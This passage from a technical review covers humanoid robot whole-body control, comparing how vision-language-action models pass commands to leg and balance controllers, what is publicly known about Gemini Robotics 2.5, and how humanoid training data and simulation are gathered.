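|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cola can | 66.7% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Move a cup to or from a low shelf | 93.3% | Not possible | 80.0% |
| Put a bottle in a pedal bin | Not possible | Not possible | 85.0% |

The pedal bin is the clearest case. The robot has to press the pedal with its foot to open the lid, and neither of the narrower interfaces can send that command, so more training wouldn't help. On the low shelf, decoupled control did slightly better than the full interface, though with five attempts each the difference could be chance. But it took about 42 steps to place the cola can, compared with 12 for the full interface, which gave the robot many more opportunities to drift or stumble.

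A wider interface can make the robot perform worse. In the same study, describing the movement as that of a human body took 81 numbers instead of 32, and average progress on four tasks fell from 88% to 75%. At the pedal bin, the robot often raised its heel without raising its toes far enough to get the foot onto the pedal.

The direction flags in *WholeBodyVLA* are an even stronger example, because they carry less information than a walking velocity. When the researchers replaced their leg controller with one that follows velocities, based on an earlier controller called HOMIE, completed tasks fell from 52 of 75 to 19 of 75. The robot stumbled, strayed from its path or turned when it should have gone straight. The simpler command was easier for the controller to carry out accurately. However, the flag-based controller was also trained to stop precisely and to balance against recorded arm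 movements, so the flags may explain only part of the difference.

A more general weakness of velocity commands is that small errors in speed add up to an error in position unless something corrects them, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes. A position command leaves more of this correction to the controller, which can keep reducing the remaining distance to the target.

A robot's foot can miss the pedal even when the controller commands every joint. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller at Nvidia to imitate 700 hours of recorded human movement. On a real G1, it completed 123 of 124 test movements. The upper body was off by an average of 2.2 cm and the feet by 5.4 cm. An error of 5.4 cm could make the robot miss a small pedal or put a foot against the bin.

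These interfaces also don't include the force that the robot expects. *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes a hybrid in which a model-based planner predicts the interaction forces and supplies them to a learned walking policy. The robot can then prepare its legs for a load if the prediction is right.

### One policy for every joint

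A single policy could avoid the interface problem by turning images directly into commands for the whole body. *ViLoMan* (2026) uses such a policy, which takes input from the robot's cameras and body sensors and controls the upper and lower body together. While the robot is working, the policy doesn't need a recorded movement to follow or an intermediate command such as a walking velocity. *ViLoMan* tests the policy on closing a door, which requires the robot to approach, make contact and keep pushing while it balances.

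A VLA is meant to handle a much wider range of instructions than closing a door. A large model is also too slow to balance the robot on its own. In *OpenHLM*, each VLA prediction takes about 90 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor, while the controller below it needs to act every 20 milliseconds. Predicting several movements at once fills the gap, but the later ones rely on old information. *WholeBodyVLA* lists a version in which the VLA sets the leg joints directly, without the balance controller, but gives no scores for it, so the paper doesn't show how the two designs compare.

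Most large systems advertised as controlling the whole body still have layers. Helix 02, which Figure describes as a single neural system, has three parts. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction. The middle one uses images, touch and body state to set targets for every joint 200 times a second. The fastest runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. Figure trained this part in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of human movement. The system is "whole-body" because the middle part sets targets for the legs, arms and fingers together.

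In Figure's main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions. It closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full, and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. A system that only sends walking velocities to the legs couldn't do either. But Figure doesn't say how many attempts it made. If each action succeeded 99% of the time and failures were independent, with no recoveries, the robot would finish the sequence in 0.99⁶¹ ≈ 54% of attempts. One successful video is compatible with that rate, and with much lower or higher ones.

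*OpenHLM* reports a more controlled comparison. A G1 had to take the fruit named in its instruction, one piece from a low table and one from a higher table, and put them in separate containers on a tall shelf. The version that commanded all joints achieved 87.5% average progress after about 1.1 hours of demonstrations. GR00T N1.6 reached 57.5% and Ψ₀, another humanoid VLA, 48.8%, each with decoupled control and 2.7 hours of demonstrations.

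This result is less convincing evidence for controlling all joints together than it looks, because the two weaker systems failed largely by grasping poorly and not following the instruction to the right fruit, which has little to do with the legs. Ψ₀ also stopped short of the tall shelf, which suggests weaker walking. The models also differed in other ways, so the pedal-bin test is better evidence about the interface.

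### The evidence for layers and for joint training

The arguments for layers are safety, speed and reuse. The safety argument is that a separate controller can keep the robot standing when the VLA is slow or wrong, or when its connection fails. Engineers can also test the controller against thousands of simulated pushes without running a VLA. *HANDOFF* (2026) trained its controllers with pushes that changed the body's speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction, and they kept the robot upright when the pushes were four times as strong. The tests score standing and resuming the commanded movement separately, which is sensible because a robot that stays upright may still drop what it is carrying. The tests don't measure whether the VLA's commands are safe for people nearby.

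There is firmer evidence that controllers can be reused across robots. *X-WBC* (2026) trained one controller for two humanoids, the G1 and the H2. On the G1, it followed 98.6% of the training movements, compared with 97.7% for a controller trained on one robot. On the H2, the figures were 93.2% and 92.2%. The gains are small, but sharing a controller didn't make performance worse on either robot. Nvidia is also reusing SONIC. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the GR00T N1.7 release documents whole-body control based on it.

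However, a controller's general ability may not matter for a particular job. Luo and colleagues compared SONIC with the open-source version of HOMIE on commands to walk and run at up to 5 m/s. SONIC stayed up in 98.5% of runs and HOMIE in 43.0%. But HOMIE's performance collapsed above about 2 m/s, which is faster than a robot is likely to move while emptying a bin. In *HANDOFF*, SONIC, AMO and HOMIE each hit 87% to 92% of the hand targets that their arms could reach in principle, while FALCON hit 63%.

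Some evidence favours splitting even the fast controller. *FALCON* trains one policy for the upper body and another for the lower body, but gives both the same information about the state of the whole robot. With forces applied to the robot's hands, the two policies learned faster and followed their targets more accurately than a single policy for all joints. So training all the joints as one policy may matter less than sharing information. However, this result concerns balance and tracking, and FALCON's policies don't have to decide when to press a pedal with a foot.

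The case for joint training is strongest for that kind of choice. A policy that commands the arms and walking together can learn to stop where the next grasp will work, as the box-loading test suggests. If it also controls each foot, it can use the foot as a tool. A VLA can provide both benefits without having to keep the robot upright. On present evidence, the most promising design uses a VLA to set the whole body's movement and a separate fast controller to carry it out. Newer systems often keep this division but change the model that sets the movement. *WholeBodyWAM* (2026), for instance, jointly predicts future camera images, hand actions and commands for a whole-body controller.

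The choice of controller still makes a large difference. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) paired GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 with five controllers on ten simulated bathroom tasks, training each pair on 50 demonstrations per task. Success rates ranged from 5% to 79% across the pairs and types of task. For GR00T on single-skill tasks, the controller with the highest success rate had more falls than SONIC, even among attempts that counted as successful. An engineer who compares only success rates could therefore choose a controller that leads to more falls.

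The same researchers also tested twelve policies with SONIC on 234 simulated household tasks, including some that combined two to four skills, often with walking in between. SmolVLA, a small VLA, succeeded in 73.9% of attempts at familiar single-skill tasks but only 17.4% at familiar combinations. For XR-1, the best policy overall, the success rate dropped only from 85.2% to 75.1%. All twelve policies used the same controller, so the upper model accounts for much of the difference in how well the robot combines skills. XR-1 succeeded in only 25.2% of attempts at new tasks in familiar rooms, and 8.2% when the rooms were also new.

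## What is known about whole-body control in Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind has published enough to trace how a user's instruction reaches the VLA, but much less about what happens between the VLA and the robot's legs. It gave more detail in 2025, when its models controlled only a humanoid's upper body. Some of that design has carried over to Gemini Robotics 2.5, and more of it may have.

### From an instruction to a movement

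When someone asks an Apollo 2 to empty a bin, the ER model handles the request first. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a short public document on the model's design, uses and limits, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs, but only text as output. The ER model therefore can't move the robot itself, so it writes a narrower instruction for the VLA, such as "pick up the bag".

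The VLA combines this text with camera images. It probably also receives joint angles and similar readings from the robot's body. Google DeepMind mentions only vision and language when describing the main VLA, but its model card for the smaller VLA, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), also lists numerical readings of the robot's posture. A walking humanoid especially needs these readings because the bag it is carrying can hide its legs from the camera.

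The VLA then outputs movements, but the public account is vague from this point on. Parada wrote in July that version 2 converts visual and text input into "motor control". That could mean a target angle for every joint, a force for every motor, or a walking direction together with positions for the hands. The type of output affects which tasks a robot can do. In *OpenHLM*'s pedal-bin test, a robot could open the lid only if the upper model could command a foot.

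### The 2025 design and its delay

The technical report on the first version, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), describes two neural networks. The larger one, the backbone, ran in a data centre. It was distilled from the first ER model, meaning it was smaller than that model and learned to imitate it. The other network, the action decoder, ran on the robot's own computer and partly made up for the backbone's delay.

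Google DeepMind cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. Turning a camera image into a batch of movement commands took about 250 milliseconds in total. Each batch contained several commands, so the robot could still carry out 50 a second.

A rate of 50 commands a second doesn't mean that the robot reacted to 50 new images a second. The robot carries out about 12 commands between when a camera takes an image and when that image can affect its movement. A robot walking at 0.3 m/s covers 7.5 cm in this time, and one walking at Apollo 2's listed top speed covers about 35 cm. The delay matters less when a robot stands still and reaches for a bag, because the bag usually hasn't moved since the camera took the image.

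Balance is less forgiving. In the simplified walking model from the discussion of layered control, engineers can calculate how far forward a robot must press on the floor to come to rest without taking a step:

ξ = c + v / √(g/z)

Here c is how far the centre of mass is ahead of the middle of the foot, v is its forward speed, z is its height and g is gravitational acceleration. Suppose a bump leaves a robot's centre of mass 2 cm ahead of the middle of the foot, moving forward at 0.2 m/s at a height of 0.9 m. Then ξ is about 8 cm. On a foot 22 cm long, the toes are 11 cm from the middle, so the robot can keep its balance by pressing down with its toes.

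If the robot doesn't react, ξ grows in proportion to e^(t·√(g/z)). After 250 milliseconds it is about 18 cm, well beyond the toes, and the robot has to step forward to avoid falling. If its hands are in a bin, that step may ruin the grasp. A VLA with the 2025 delay could choose where a humanoid should stand, but it would be poorly suited to recovering from a stumble.

The product pages for Gemini Robotics 2.5 don't give a delay or a control rate. Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, reports that the new version completes tasks 20% to 30% faster than version 2. This speedup could come from more direct movements or fewer repeated grasps, so it doesn't show that the model reacts sooner.

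The main VLA probably still runs at least partly outside the robot, on a computer that could be in a data centre, as in 2025, or in the same building. On-Device 2, which works without a network connection, would be less necessary if the full VLA already fitted on the robot. The Google DeepMind page for the 2.5 family also still separates the main VLA from a lightweight one for the robot's hardware.

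It is also unclear which Gemini model the 2.5 VLA is based on. Google DeepMind says ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the 2.5 VLA, Dotson reports only that the capabilities behind Gemini 4 Argon, Google's large general-purpose model, helped robots learn more skills and learn them faster. Google DeepMind may have built the VLA from Argon, or its researchers may have used Argon as a tool. If they built the VLA from Argon, they probably had to shrink Argon first, as they did with the original backbone, because large models tend to respond slowly.

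### Writing out a thought before moving

In September 2025, version 1.5 of the VLA added the ability to also write short pieces of reasoning in ordinary language, alternating them with movements. In Google DeepMind's example of sorting laundry by colour, the model matched colours to bins, then chose a step, such as putting a red sweater in the black bin. Its reasoning could also cover details of the movement, such as pulling the sweater closer to make it easier to grasp.

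The VLA's notes split the difficult translation from instruction to movement into two easier ones. "Pick up the red sweater" corresponds to a particular arm movement in a way that "sort the laundry" doesn't, and a robot's training data is likely to include many instructions of that kind. The ER model also breaks tasks into steps, but it plans the whole job, while the VLA's notes concern the next few seconds. For a robot emptying a bin, a useful note might be "the bag is caught on the left side, so lift that side first".

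Written reasoning takes time to generate, so it could help a humanoid choose where to stand or which hand to use, but not recover from a stumble.

Versions 2 and 2.5 may have kept the ability to write out reasoning as text. Parada wrote that version 2 lets robots "reason through every movement". Google DeepMind says that the 2.5 VLA uses reasoning to adapt its behaviour to changing situations, and that a robot can explain its approach while acting. These statements are consistent with a VLA that generates written reasoning. But the ER model also handles conversation with users, so the explanations could come from there, and "reasoning" could refer to calculations that never appear as text. Even if the VLA writes out its reasoning, the text may not fully explain why the legs moved as they did.

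### Adjusting the centre of gravity

Google DeepMind's clearest statement about the legs is that Gemini Robotics 2.5 keeps adjusting the robot's centre of gravity instead of reaching from a fixed stance. For a robot, the centre of gravity is in practice the same point as the centre of mass.

Keeping the hips fixed limits how far a humanoid can lean without falling. For example, a 75 kg humanoid might have 40 kg of its mass above the hips, centred 0.4 m above them. If it leans forward 45 degrees to reach into a bin without moving its hips, the upper body's centre of mass moves forward by 0.4 × sin 45° = 0.28 m, and the whole robot's moves forward by (40 / 75) × 0.28 = 0.15 m. If the robot's centre of mass started above the middle of a 22 cm foot, the toes would be only 0.11 m ahead of it, so the robot would fall forward.

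People avoid this by pushing their hips back as they bend, and a humanoid can do the same. Moving its hips back about 20 cm is enough to cancel the shift, assuming the legs move half as far on average. The ankles, knees and hips all have to move for the hand to reach the bag. The robot could also bend its knees and lean less, or put one foot forward to extend the support polygon under its new centre of mass. The choice depends on the room, since a wall behind the robot rules out pushing the hips back and a box on the floor may rule out the step.

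A controller that treats the legs as a stand for the arms can't make these choices very well. The short statement about the centre of gravity is therefore a meaningful claim about combining walking and manipulation, but it isn't new in 2.5. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) already credited the July version with managing the centre of gravity to reduce the risk of falls. The statement describes what the robot does but doesn't identify the program that does it.

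### Does the VLA balance the robot itself?

Google DeepMind says that the VLA controls humanoids "from feet to fingertips" and turns intent into whole-body control, which suggests that it commands the legs directly. SiliconANGLE likewise describes a VLA as turning a plan into low-level motor commands, but it is explaining how humanoids with two models work in general.

Phrases like "feet to fingertips" are weak evidence about the design. Figure uses similar language for Helix 02, which has a separate component for balance. The phrase would also fairly describe a VLA that sets targets for every joint and leaves the fast corrections to another program.

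There is better evidence that Gemini Robotics has a separate low-level controller. In a 2025 interview in *Google's new robotics AI can run without the cloud*, Parada said that a reasoning model evaluates what is safe, and the VLA generates options and then calls a low-level controller. That controller typically has safety-critical limits, such as on an arm's speed or force. The system she described didn't yet control legs, so this design may have changed since.

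In the more recent model card for On-Device 2, from July 2026, Google DeepMind recommends that developers use low-level controllers for balance, force control and planning movements that avoid collisions. This advice concerns the smaller VLA, but it shows that the company still expected a separate program to handle balance in at least some of its systems.

The way the robot stops also suggests that a separate controller keeps it balanced. Google reports that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. ER 2 outputs only text, so it can signal a stop, but another program has to keep a legged robot standing until the person leaves. The VLA could do this if it keeps running during the stop, but a separate controller is a simpler explanation and would also protect the robot if the network connection failed.

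Gemini Robotics 2.5 therefore most likely uses a VLA to set movements for the whole body and a faster controller to carry them out and keep the robot balanced, as most other large humanoid systems do. It is less certain how much detail the VLA can specify. It might set an angle for each knee and ankle, or it might send only a walking direction, a body height and a lean, from which the controller computes the steps.

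The public demonstrations don't show whether the VLA controls the legs directly or a separate program does. A robot could carry a watering can to a bottom shelf either way, since the job requires walking, stopping and crouching but not placing either foot in a particular spot. Pressing a pedal or nudging a door shut with one foot would be more informative. A tester with access could check whether a separate program keeps the robot upright by disconnecting the VLA while the robot is carrying something and seeing whether it stays standing.

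### One model for several bodies and hands

The first Gemini Robotics model needed extra training before it could control a humanoid. Version 1.5 removed that step for the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms, and the upper body of Apollo. In version 2, a single checkpoint also worked with different hands on Apollo 2. Dotson reports that 2.5, like earlier models, works natively with Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo.

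These robots need very different outputs. If a VLA sends one number for each degree of freedom, a single set of commands has roughly the following size:

| Robot | Numbers for the hands | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Franka Duo with two grippers | 2 | 16 |
| Apollo 2 with 12 degrees of freedom in its hands | 12 | 35 |
| Apollo 2 with two SharpaWave hands | 44 | 67 |

The Franka total assumes seven joints in each arm, and the Apollo totals are the ones worked out earlier from the robot's directory entry.

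Differences in the number of joints are the easier problem. Physical Intelligence's π0 model, for example, fills the unused places in the list with zeros when a robot has fewer joints. Nvidia's GR00T N1 has separate input and output layers for each type of robot, with a shared model between them. Google DeepMind doesn't explain on its product pages which method Gemini Robotics 2.5 uses, or whether the model identifies the robot's body from a label, camera images or joint readings.

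The numbers also mean different things on different bodies. To grasp the rim of a bin bag, a gripper has to be in the right place and then close, and closing takes one number. A SharpaWave hand needs 22 numbers, and its thumb has to meet its fingers on the other side of the plastic. Knowledge of the task, such as where the rim is and which way to pull, can carry over between the two.

Changing a robot's hands can also affect how it uses its legs. A longer hand lets the robot stop further from the bin, and a heavier one shifts the robot's centre of mass when the arm is extended. A model that controls several types of hand therefore has to learn a slightly different way of standing for each, unless the low-level controller makes the adjustment.

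The shared checkpoint may not work equally well on every robot body. According to humanoid.guide, version 2 succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts at several tasks with the SharpaWave hands, including tying a bin bag, while the Franka Duo's grippers scored above 70% on a different set of tasks. These results therefore don't directly compare the hands, but Google DeepMind also says that manipulation with many fingers remains challenging.

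### The smaller On-Device 2 model

Google DeepMind built On-Device 2 from Gemma, its family of smaller open models, and from the technology of Gemini Robotics 1.5. On-Device 2 may therefore differ in design as well as size from the main VLA, which made Apollo 2 walk in July.

Its purpose is also narrower. Google DeepMind tested it mainly on two-armed robots that manipulate objects while standing in place, and its safety evaluation does not cover whole-body control or mobile robots. The company lists robots with many degrees of freedom as a known weakness, so a 67-degree-of-freedom Apollo 2 would be particularly hard for it to control. SiliconANGLE's description of it as a model for the onboard computers of humanoids could give the impression that it makes them walk.

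Within that scope, On-Device 2 adapts to new robots much better than its predecessor did. On the SO101, a small low-cost arm, its success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as Google DeepMind gave it more hours of data per task. The previous on-device model reached 6.7%. On a robot from the company Dexmate, On-Device 2 reached 75.6% and the older model 33.3%. Neither robot was in the original training data. Google DeepMind considers On-Device 2 competitive with the larger VLA on tasks similar to those in its training.

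Google DeepMind's page for the whole family says that Gemini Robotics can adapt to any two-armed robot in just a few hours, "scaling its intelligence from arms to complex humanoid bodies". In July, Parada made the claim about On-Device 2 and new two-armed robots, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Adapting to new arms that quickly is impressive, but it does not show that a new humanoid can learn to walk and carry things in the same time, because a robot on legs also has to avoid falling while it learns.

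## How the model learns whole-body skills

A VLA learns to move mostly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer saves the camera images, the joint readings, the instruction and every command the robot receives. During training, the model predicts the commands from the images, readings and instruction, and an algorithm adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to the recorded commands. To learn to walk and handle objects in one task, the model therefore needs recordings of humanoids doing both, which are much scarcer than recordings of robot arms at a table.

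### Why recordings of walking robots are scarce

Google DeepMind was short of humanoid data even before its models controlled legs. Its technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a large dataset for the two-armed ALOHA robot, a moderate one for the Franka arms, and little data for the Apollo humanoid, which was also much harder to control.

Walking adds to the shortage because it takes up recording time. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to pull a bag out of a bin, and an operator at a table needs another 10 seconds to reset the scene. An hour of work then contains 30 minutes of bag handling. If the robot also has to walk to the bin, carry the bag away and come back, and each cycle takes a minute, an hour contains only 10 minutes of bag handling.

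The recordings also need to cover more situations. An arm at a table has a fixed base, so the operator only needs to vary the objects. A walking robot can arrive too far to one side, too close, or at the wrong angle. Three values each for sideways position, distance and angle make 27 combinations, even if the bin stays in one place. Lu and colleagues' box test shows why the recordings need this variety, since both of their models did much worse when the robot started from an unfamiliar position.

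Mistakes are also more serious. A gripper that misses a bag wastes a few seconds, but a 75 kg humanoid that falls can break a hand or hurt someone. Operators need clear floor space, and often a safety frame or a second person ready to stop the robot.

### Steering legs and hands at once

A person usually teleoperates a robot arm by moving a matching arm or a handheld controller, and the robot copies the movement. A humanoid also needs commands for its legs, but the operator's hands are already controlling the arms.

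One solution is to control the walking with a separate device. The operator wears a headset that shows the robot's camera view, moves the robot's hands with tracked controllers or gloves, and sets the walking speed and direction with a thumbstick or pedals. The low-level controller works out the individual steps. This setup is fairly easy to learn, but an operator will probably stop the robot before doing anything delicate, and a model that imitates the recordings will then tend to stop as well. The operator also can't use a thumbstick to place the robot's left foot on a pedal.

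The other solution is to track the operator's whole body. Software maps the person's posture onto the robot's joints, and the robot steps when the person steps. Recordings made this way can include pressing a pedal with a foot, as in *OpenHLM*'s pedal-bin test, or pushing a drawer with a hip.

One problem with whole-body tracking is that people and robots have different proportions. If the software shortens each of the operator's steps by 10% to suit the robot's legs, the robot will be 30 cm behind after the operator has walked 3 m. Another is that the operator can't feel what the robot is carrying. A humanoid that lifts a 5 kg bag has to lean back slightly, but the operator, holding nothing, has no reason to. If the low-level controller adds the lean, the operator's commands no longer match the robot's actual posture, and engineers have to decide which of the two to train the VLA to produce.

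Apptronik calls its own teleoperation system state-of-the-art but hasn't explained how its operators steer Apollo 2's legs and hands together.

### Robot Parks

Apptronik is trying to overcome the shortage with large-scale data collection. Its main site is Robot Park in Austin, and Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot* (2026) reports similar work at Google DeepMind and at customers such as Mercedes-Benz and the logistics company GXO. Apptronik plans to open sites in more cities. Apollo 2 had been the main robot at Robot Park for over a year when the company presented it in July.

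Legged and wheeled Apollo 2 robots practise logistics, manufacturing and retail jobs in Austin. People steer them for some of the work, and the robots do the rest autonomously.

Autonomous work produces recordings of mistakes that a person steering the robot wouldn't make. If the robot stops 10 cm too far from a shelf, for example, an operator can take over and move it closer, and the correction becomes an example of how to recover. Engineers can also keep successful autonomous runs as new demonstrations. Both practices are common in robot learning, but Apptronik doesn't explain how it selects its recordings.

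Apptronik and Google DeepMind use the data to train and refine the Gemini Robotics models, which then go back onto the robots. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, describes this as a continuous learning loop. Apptronik expects its next commercial robot, Apollo 3, to benefit.

The announcement doesn't give the number of robots, the hours of data, or the share of data that comes from robots with legs. That share matters most for combining walking with manipulation, because a wheeled Apollo 2 can provide good examples of where to stop and how to hold a bag, but not of how to shift weight onto one foot. Data from factories and warehouses may come mostly from wheeled robots. Apptronik designed the wheeled version to meet existing safety standards for industrial mobile robots, so it fits easily into customers' operations, but the company is still refining the safety of the walking version.

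The trial with Mercedes-Benz provides some evidence that this approach works for arms and hands. In 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Cardenas says that a few weeks of post-training (further training for a particular job) greatly improved the model's performance, which then dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line.

### Motion transfer

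Data from other robots could also help with the shortage, but the same command can produce a different movement on each body. A model trained on mixed recordings may learn separate behaviors for each robot. Google DeepMind introduced motion transfer in version 1.5 to let each robot use skills learned from the others' data.

The company has disclosed little about the method. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes it as a training recipe used with a new model architecture, and says it aligns the different robots and extracts what they have in common. The report doesn't explain exactly what the model aligns or how, so other laboratories can't use it to reproduce the method.

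Google DeepMind compared three versions of the model. The first trained on data from one robot, the second on data from all three robots, and the third on the data from all three with motion transfer. Testers alternated between the versions at the same workstation so that a worn gripper or a change in lighting would affect them all. When the robots faced unfamiliar scenes, instructions, objects and tasks, data from other robots generally helped, and motion transfer increased the benefit.

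In a harder test, each robot tried tasks that appeared only in another robot's data. ALOHA tried tasks from the Franka data, and Franka and Apollo tried tasks from the ALOHA data. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly. The other two versions' improvement over these models depended on the robot.

| Robot | Its own data | Effect of adding other robots' data | Further effect of motion transfer |
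|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Large amount | Small | Clear improvement |
| Two Franka arms | Moderate amount | Improvement | Further improvement |
| Apollo | Scarce | Largest improvement of the three | Less pronounced |

The robots completed some of these tasks, rather than only getting further before failing. It is impressive that a humanoid could do this with skills from a pair of table-mounted arms.

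However, motion transfer helped least on Apollo, the robot with the least data. Google DeepMind suggests that the alignment may work less well when bodies differ as much as a humanoid and a pair of arms. Alternatively, the extra data may have already given Apollo most of what it could use, leaving less for motion transfer to add. The experiment also didn't test whether walking or balance can transfer, because the other two robots had no legs and the 1.5 model didn't control Apollo's.

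### Adapting to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples

On-Device 2 inherits motion transfer from version 1.5. According to Parada, it can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape, sensors and degrees of freedom. Her announcement shows it on a robot from Trossen, as well as the Dexmate robot and the SO101 arm.

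She doesn't define "example". If it means one recorded attempt at a task, and recording 200 takes three hours, each attempt takes 54 seconds, including the reset. That is plausible for work at a table but would be tight for a humanoid that has to cross a room and come back.

The first on-device model seemed to need even less data. McKay, in *Google Announces On-Device Gemini Robotics Model*, reported 50 to 100 demonstrations for a new task or robot body. But teaching a familiar arm one more task is much easier than teaching an unfamiliar arm, so the two figures may not be comparable. Neither figure measures how well the robot performs afterwards, and On-Device 2 still failed about half its attempts on the SO101.

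The claim doesn't extend to new walking bodies, which need more preparation before anyone can record examples. An operator can usually start recording with a new pair of arms almost as soon as they're installed, because they can already follow position commands. A new humanoid first needs a low-level controller suited to its mass, joints and feet, so that it can stay upright while an operator records a walking task. *X-WBC* suggests that different humanoids can use some of the same training, but it trained its shared controller on both robots, so the controller didn't have to adapt to an unfamiliar one.

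### Practice in simulation with Gemini 4 Argon

A simulated humanoid can fall thousands of times without breaking anything. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), by World Labs, a company that generates 3D environments, argues that training on real hardware takes a lot of manual effort, and that failures are slow to identify and costly to recover from. But someone has to build the simulation and specify details such as the shape of a bin, the weight of its lid and the position of the hinge.

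Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon for much of this work while developing version 2.5. 智东西 gives the outline of the process, and Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes what Argon can do at several of the stages. For a robot learning to empty a bin, the process would work roughly like this:

1. A camera records the real room. Argon uses the images to build a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the room and the objects in it. Argon can also build one from video that a person records from their own point of view, or from a sketch on paper.
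2. Argon generates thousands of variations for practice. The bin might stand in a different place, for example, or a chair might block the direct route.
3. Engineers train the VLA on the simulated practice together with real demonstrations.
4. A real robot attempts the task while a camera films it. Argon watches the recording and suggests why the attempt failed, perhaps because the fingers closed before they reached the bag.
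5. Argon tests a possible fix in simulation and on a real robot. The results show what to practise next.

Reviewing failures could be especially useful for tasks that combine walking and manipulation, because the robot may make its mistake long before the failure becomes visible. If a bag falls while the robot is turning, the cause could be a poor grasp several seconds earlier. Rao says Argon's uses include labelling recordings after the event and estimating progress throughout a task. A sudden fall in estimated progress could help locate the mistake. Argon's explanation may still be wrong, so the tests in the last step are important.

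Google DeepMind already relied heavily on simulation before Argon, with more than 90% of the test runs during the development of version 1.5 done in MuJoCo, an open-source physics simulator. The company found that simulation ranked versions of the model in much the same order as tests on real robots. That is enough for choosing between versions, but training requires a more realistic simulator. A simulator that makes grasping too easy for every version can still rank them correctly, but training in it can teach them to grasp in ways that fail on real robots.

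### Contacts and balance in simulation

Simulators model a hard foot on a flat, hard floor fairly well, which is one reason walking controllers trained in simulation often work on real robots. Thin plastic bags are much harder to simulate because they fold, stick and slide, and the rubbish inside shifts as the robot lifts them. Broom bristles bend and catch on the floor. A five-fingered hand can touch an object in many places at once, and a small error at each contact can change how the object turns.

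Camera images don't directly show friction or weight, so Argon may have to estimate them. Suppose a robot pinches a bag between two fingers. To hold it against gravity, each finger must press with a force of at least

N = m·g / (2μ)

where m is the mass of the bag and μ is the friction coefficient between the finger and the plastic. For a 5 kg bag, N is 49 newtons if μ is 0.5, and 82 newtons if μ is 0.3. A robot that learned to press with 60 newtons in a simulation that used the higher value would drop the real bag.

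Balance depends on details that are easy to leave out of a simulation, such as soft flooring, delays in the motors and joints that flex under load. If these make a humanoid tilt 1 degree further than in simulation, a centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor moves an extra 0.9 m × sin 1° ≈ 1.6 cm. That is half the shift that the 5 kg bag caused in the earlier example. Tasks that combine walking and manipulation are especially vulnerable because an error at the hands, such as letting the bag slip, also affects the robot's balance.

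Engineers usually deal with this by randomly varying friction, mass and delays during training, so that the policy learns movements that work across a range of conditions. Real demonstrations can then correct some of the remaining errors.

### Results on real robots

The clearest example of Argon improving a humanoid's movements is a game of cornhole, in which players throw bean bags at a hole in a sloping board. *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲* (何, 2026) describes how Argon tracked a person's arm on video and mapped the throw onto an Apollo 2. It measured the board's position with the robot's cameras, built a simulation and practised there. It then watched the robot's real throws and adjusted the release point by a few centimetres. The process took hours, whereas building such a simulation by hand traditionally takes weeks.

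The robot eventually landed seven throws in a row, according to the developers, as cited in Antipov's *Робот посмотрел одно видео и научился новому трюку* (2026). A robot that succeeds 65% of the time has about a 5% chance of landing seven particular throws in a row, so its true success rate was probably higher, unless the developers picked the best streak from a longer session. The need to adjust the release point suggests that the simulation was close but not exact. The reported task involves only throwing, not walking.

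Rao gives an example that combines leg movement and manipulation, using Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. After Spot picked up a soda can, Argon practised balancing on three legs in a simulation with a copy of a pedal bin. Spot then pressed the real bin's pedal with its front right foot and dropped the can in. The task requires the robot to use a foot as a tool while positioning its hand, but three feet on the floor provide a much larger support polygon than the single foot a humanoid would have. Argon was also controlling Spot itself, so the demonstration doesn't show what the Gemini Robotics 2.5 VLA learned from simulated practice.

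智东西 reports that the VLA's success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so a 40% success rate would rise to between 52% and 80%. They reflect everything that changed between the two models, which may include new data from real robots as well as Argon's simulations. 智东西 doesn't report a comparison that isolates Argon's contribution, which would require Google DeepMind to train two copies of the VLA on the same real demonstrations, add the simulated practice to only one, and test both on real robots.

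## Planning long tasks and working with people and other robots

In Gemini Robotics, the VLA can take the bag out of a bin, but the embodied reasoning (ER) model keeps track of which bins are still full. Parada wrote in July that the newest ER model, ER 2, can guide a robot through tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

ER 2 probably also does the planning for Gemini Robotics 2.5. Google DeepMind described 2.5 as a new VLA, and Google's developer reference page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, lists no later ER model. ER 2's test results date from July, so they aren't evidence of progress between versions 2 and 2.5.

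### Dividing a request into steps

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives the example of a request to "clean the kitchen", which the model divides into clearing the counter, loading the dishwasher and wiping the surfaces. Each of these is still a long job, so the model may have to divide them further, into steps such as "pick up the blue mug".

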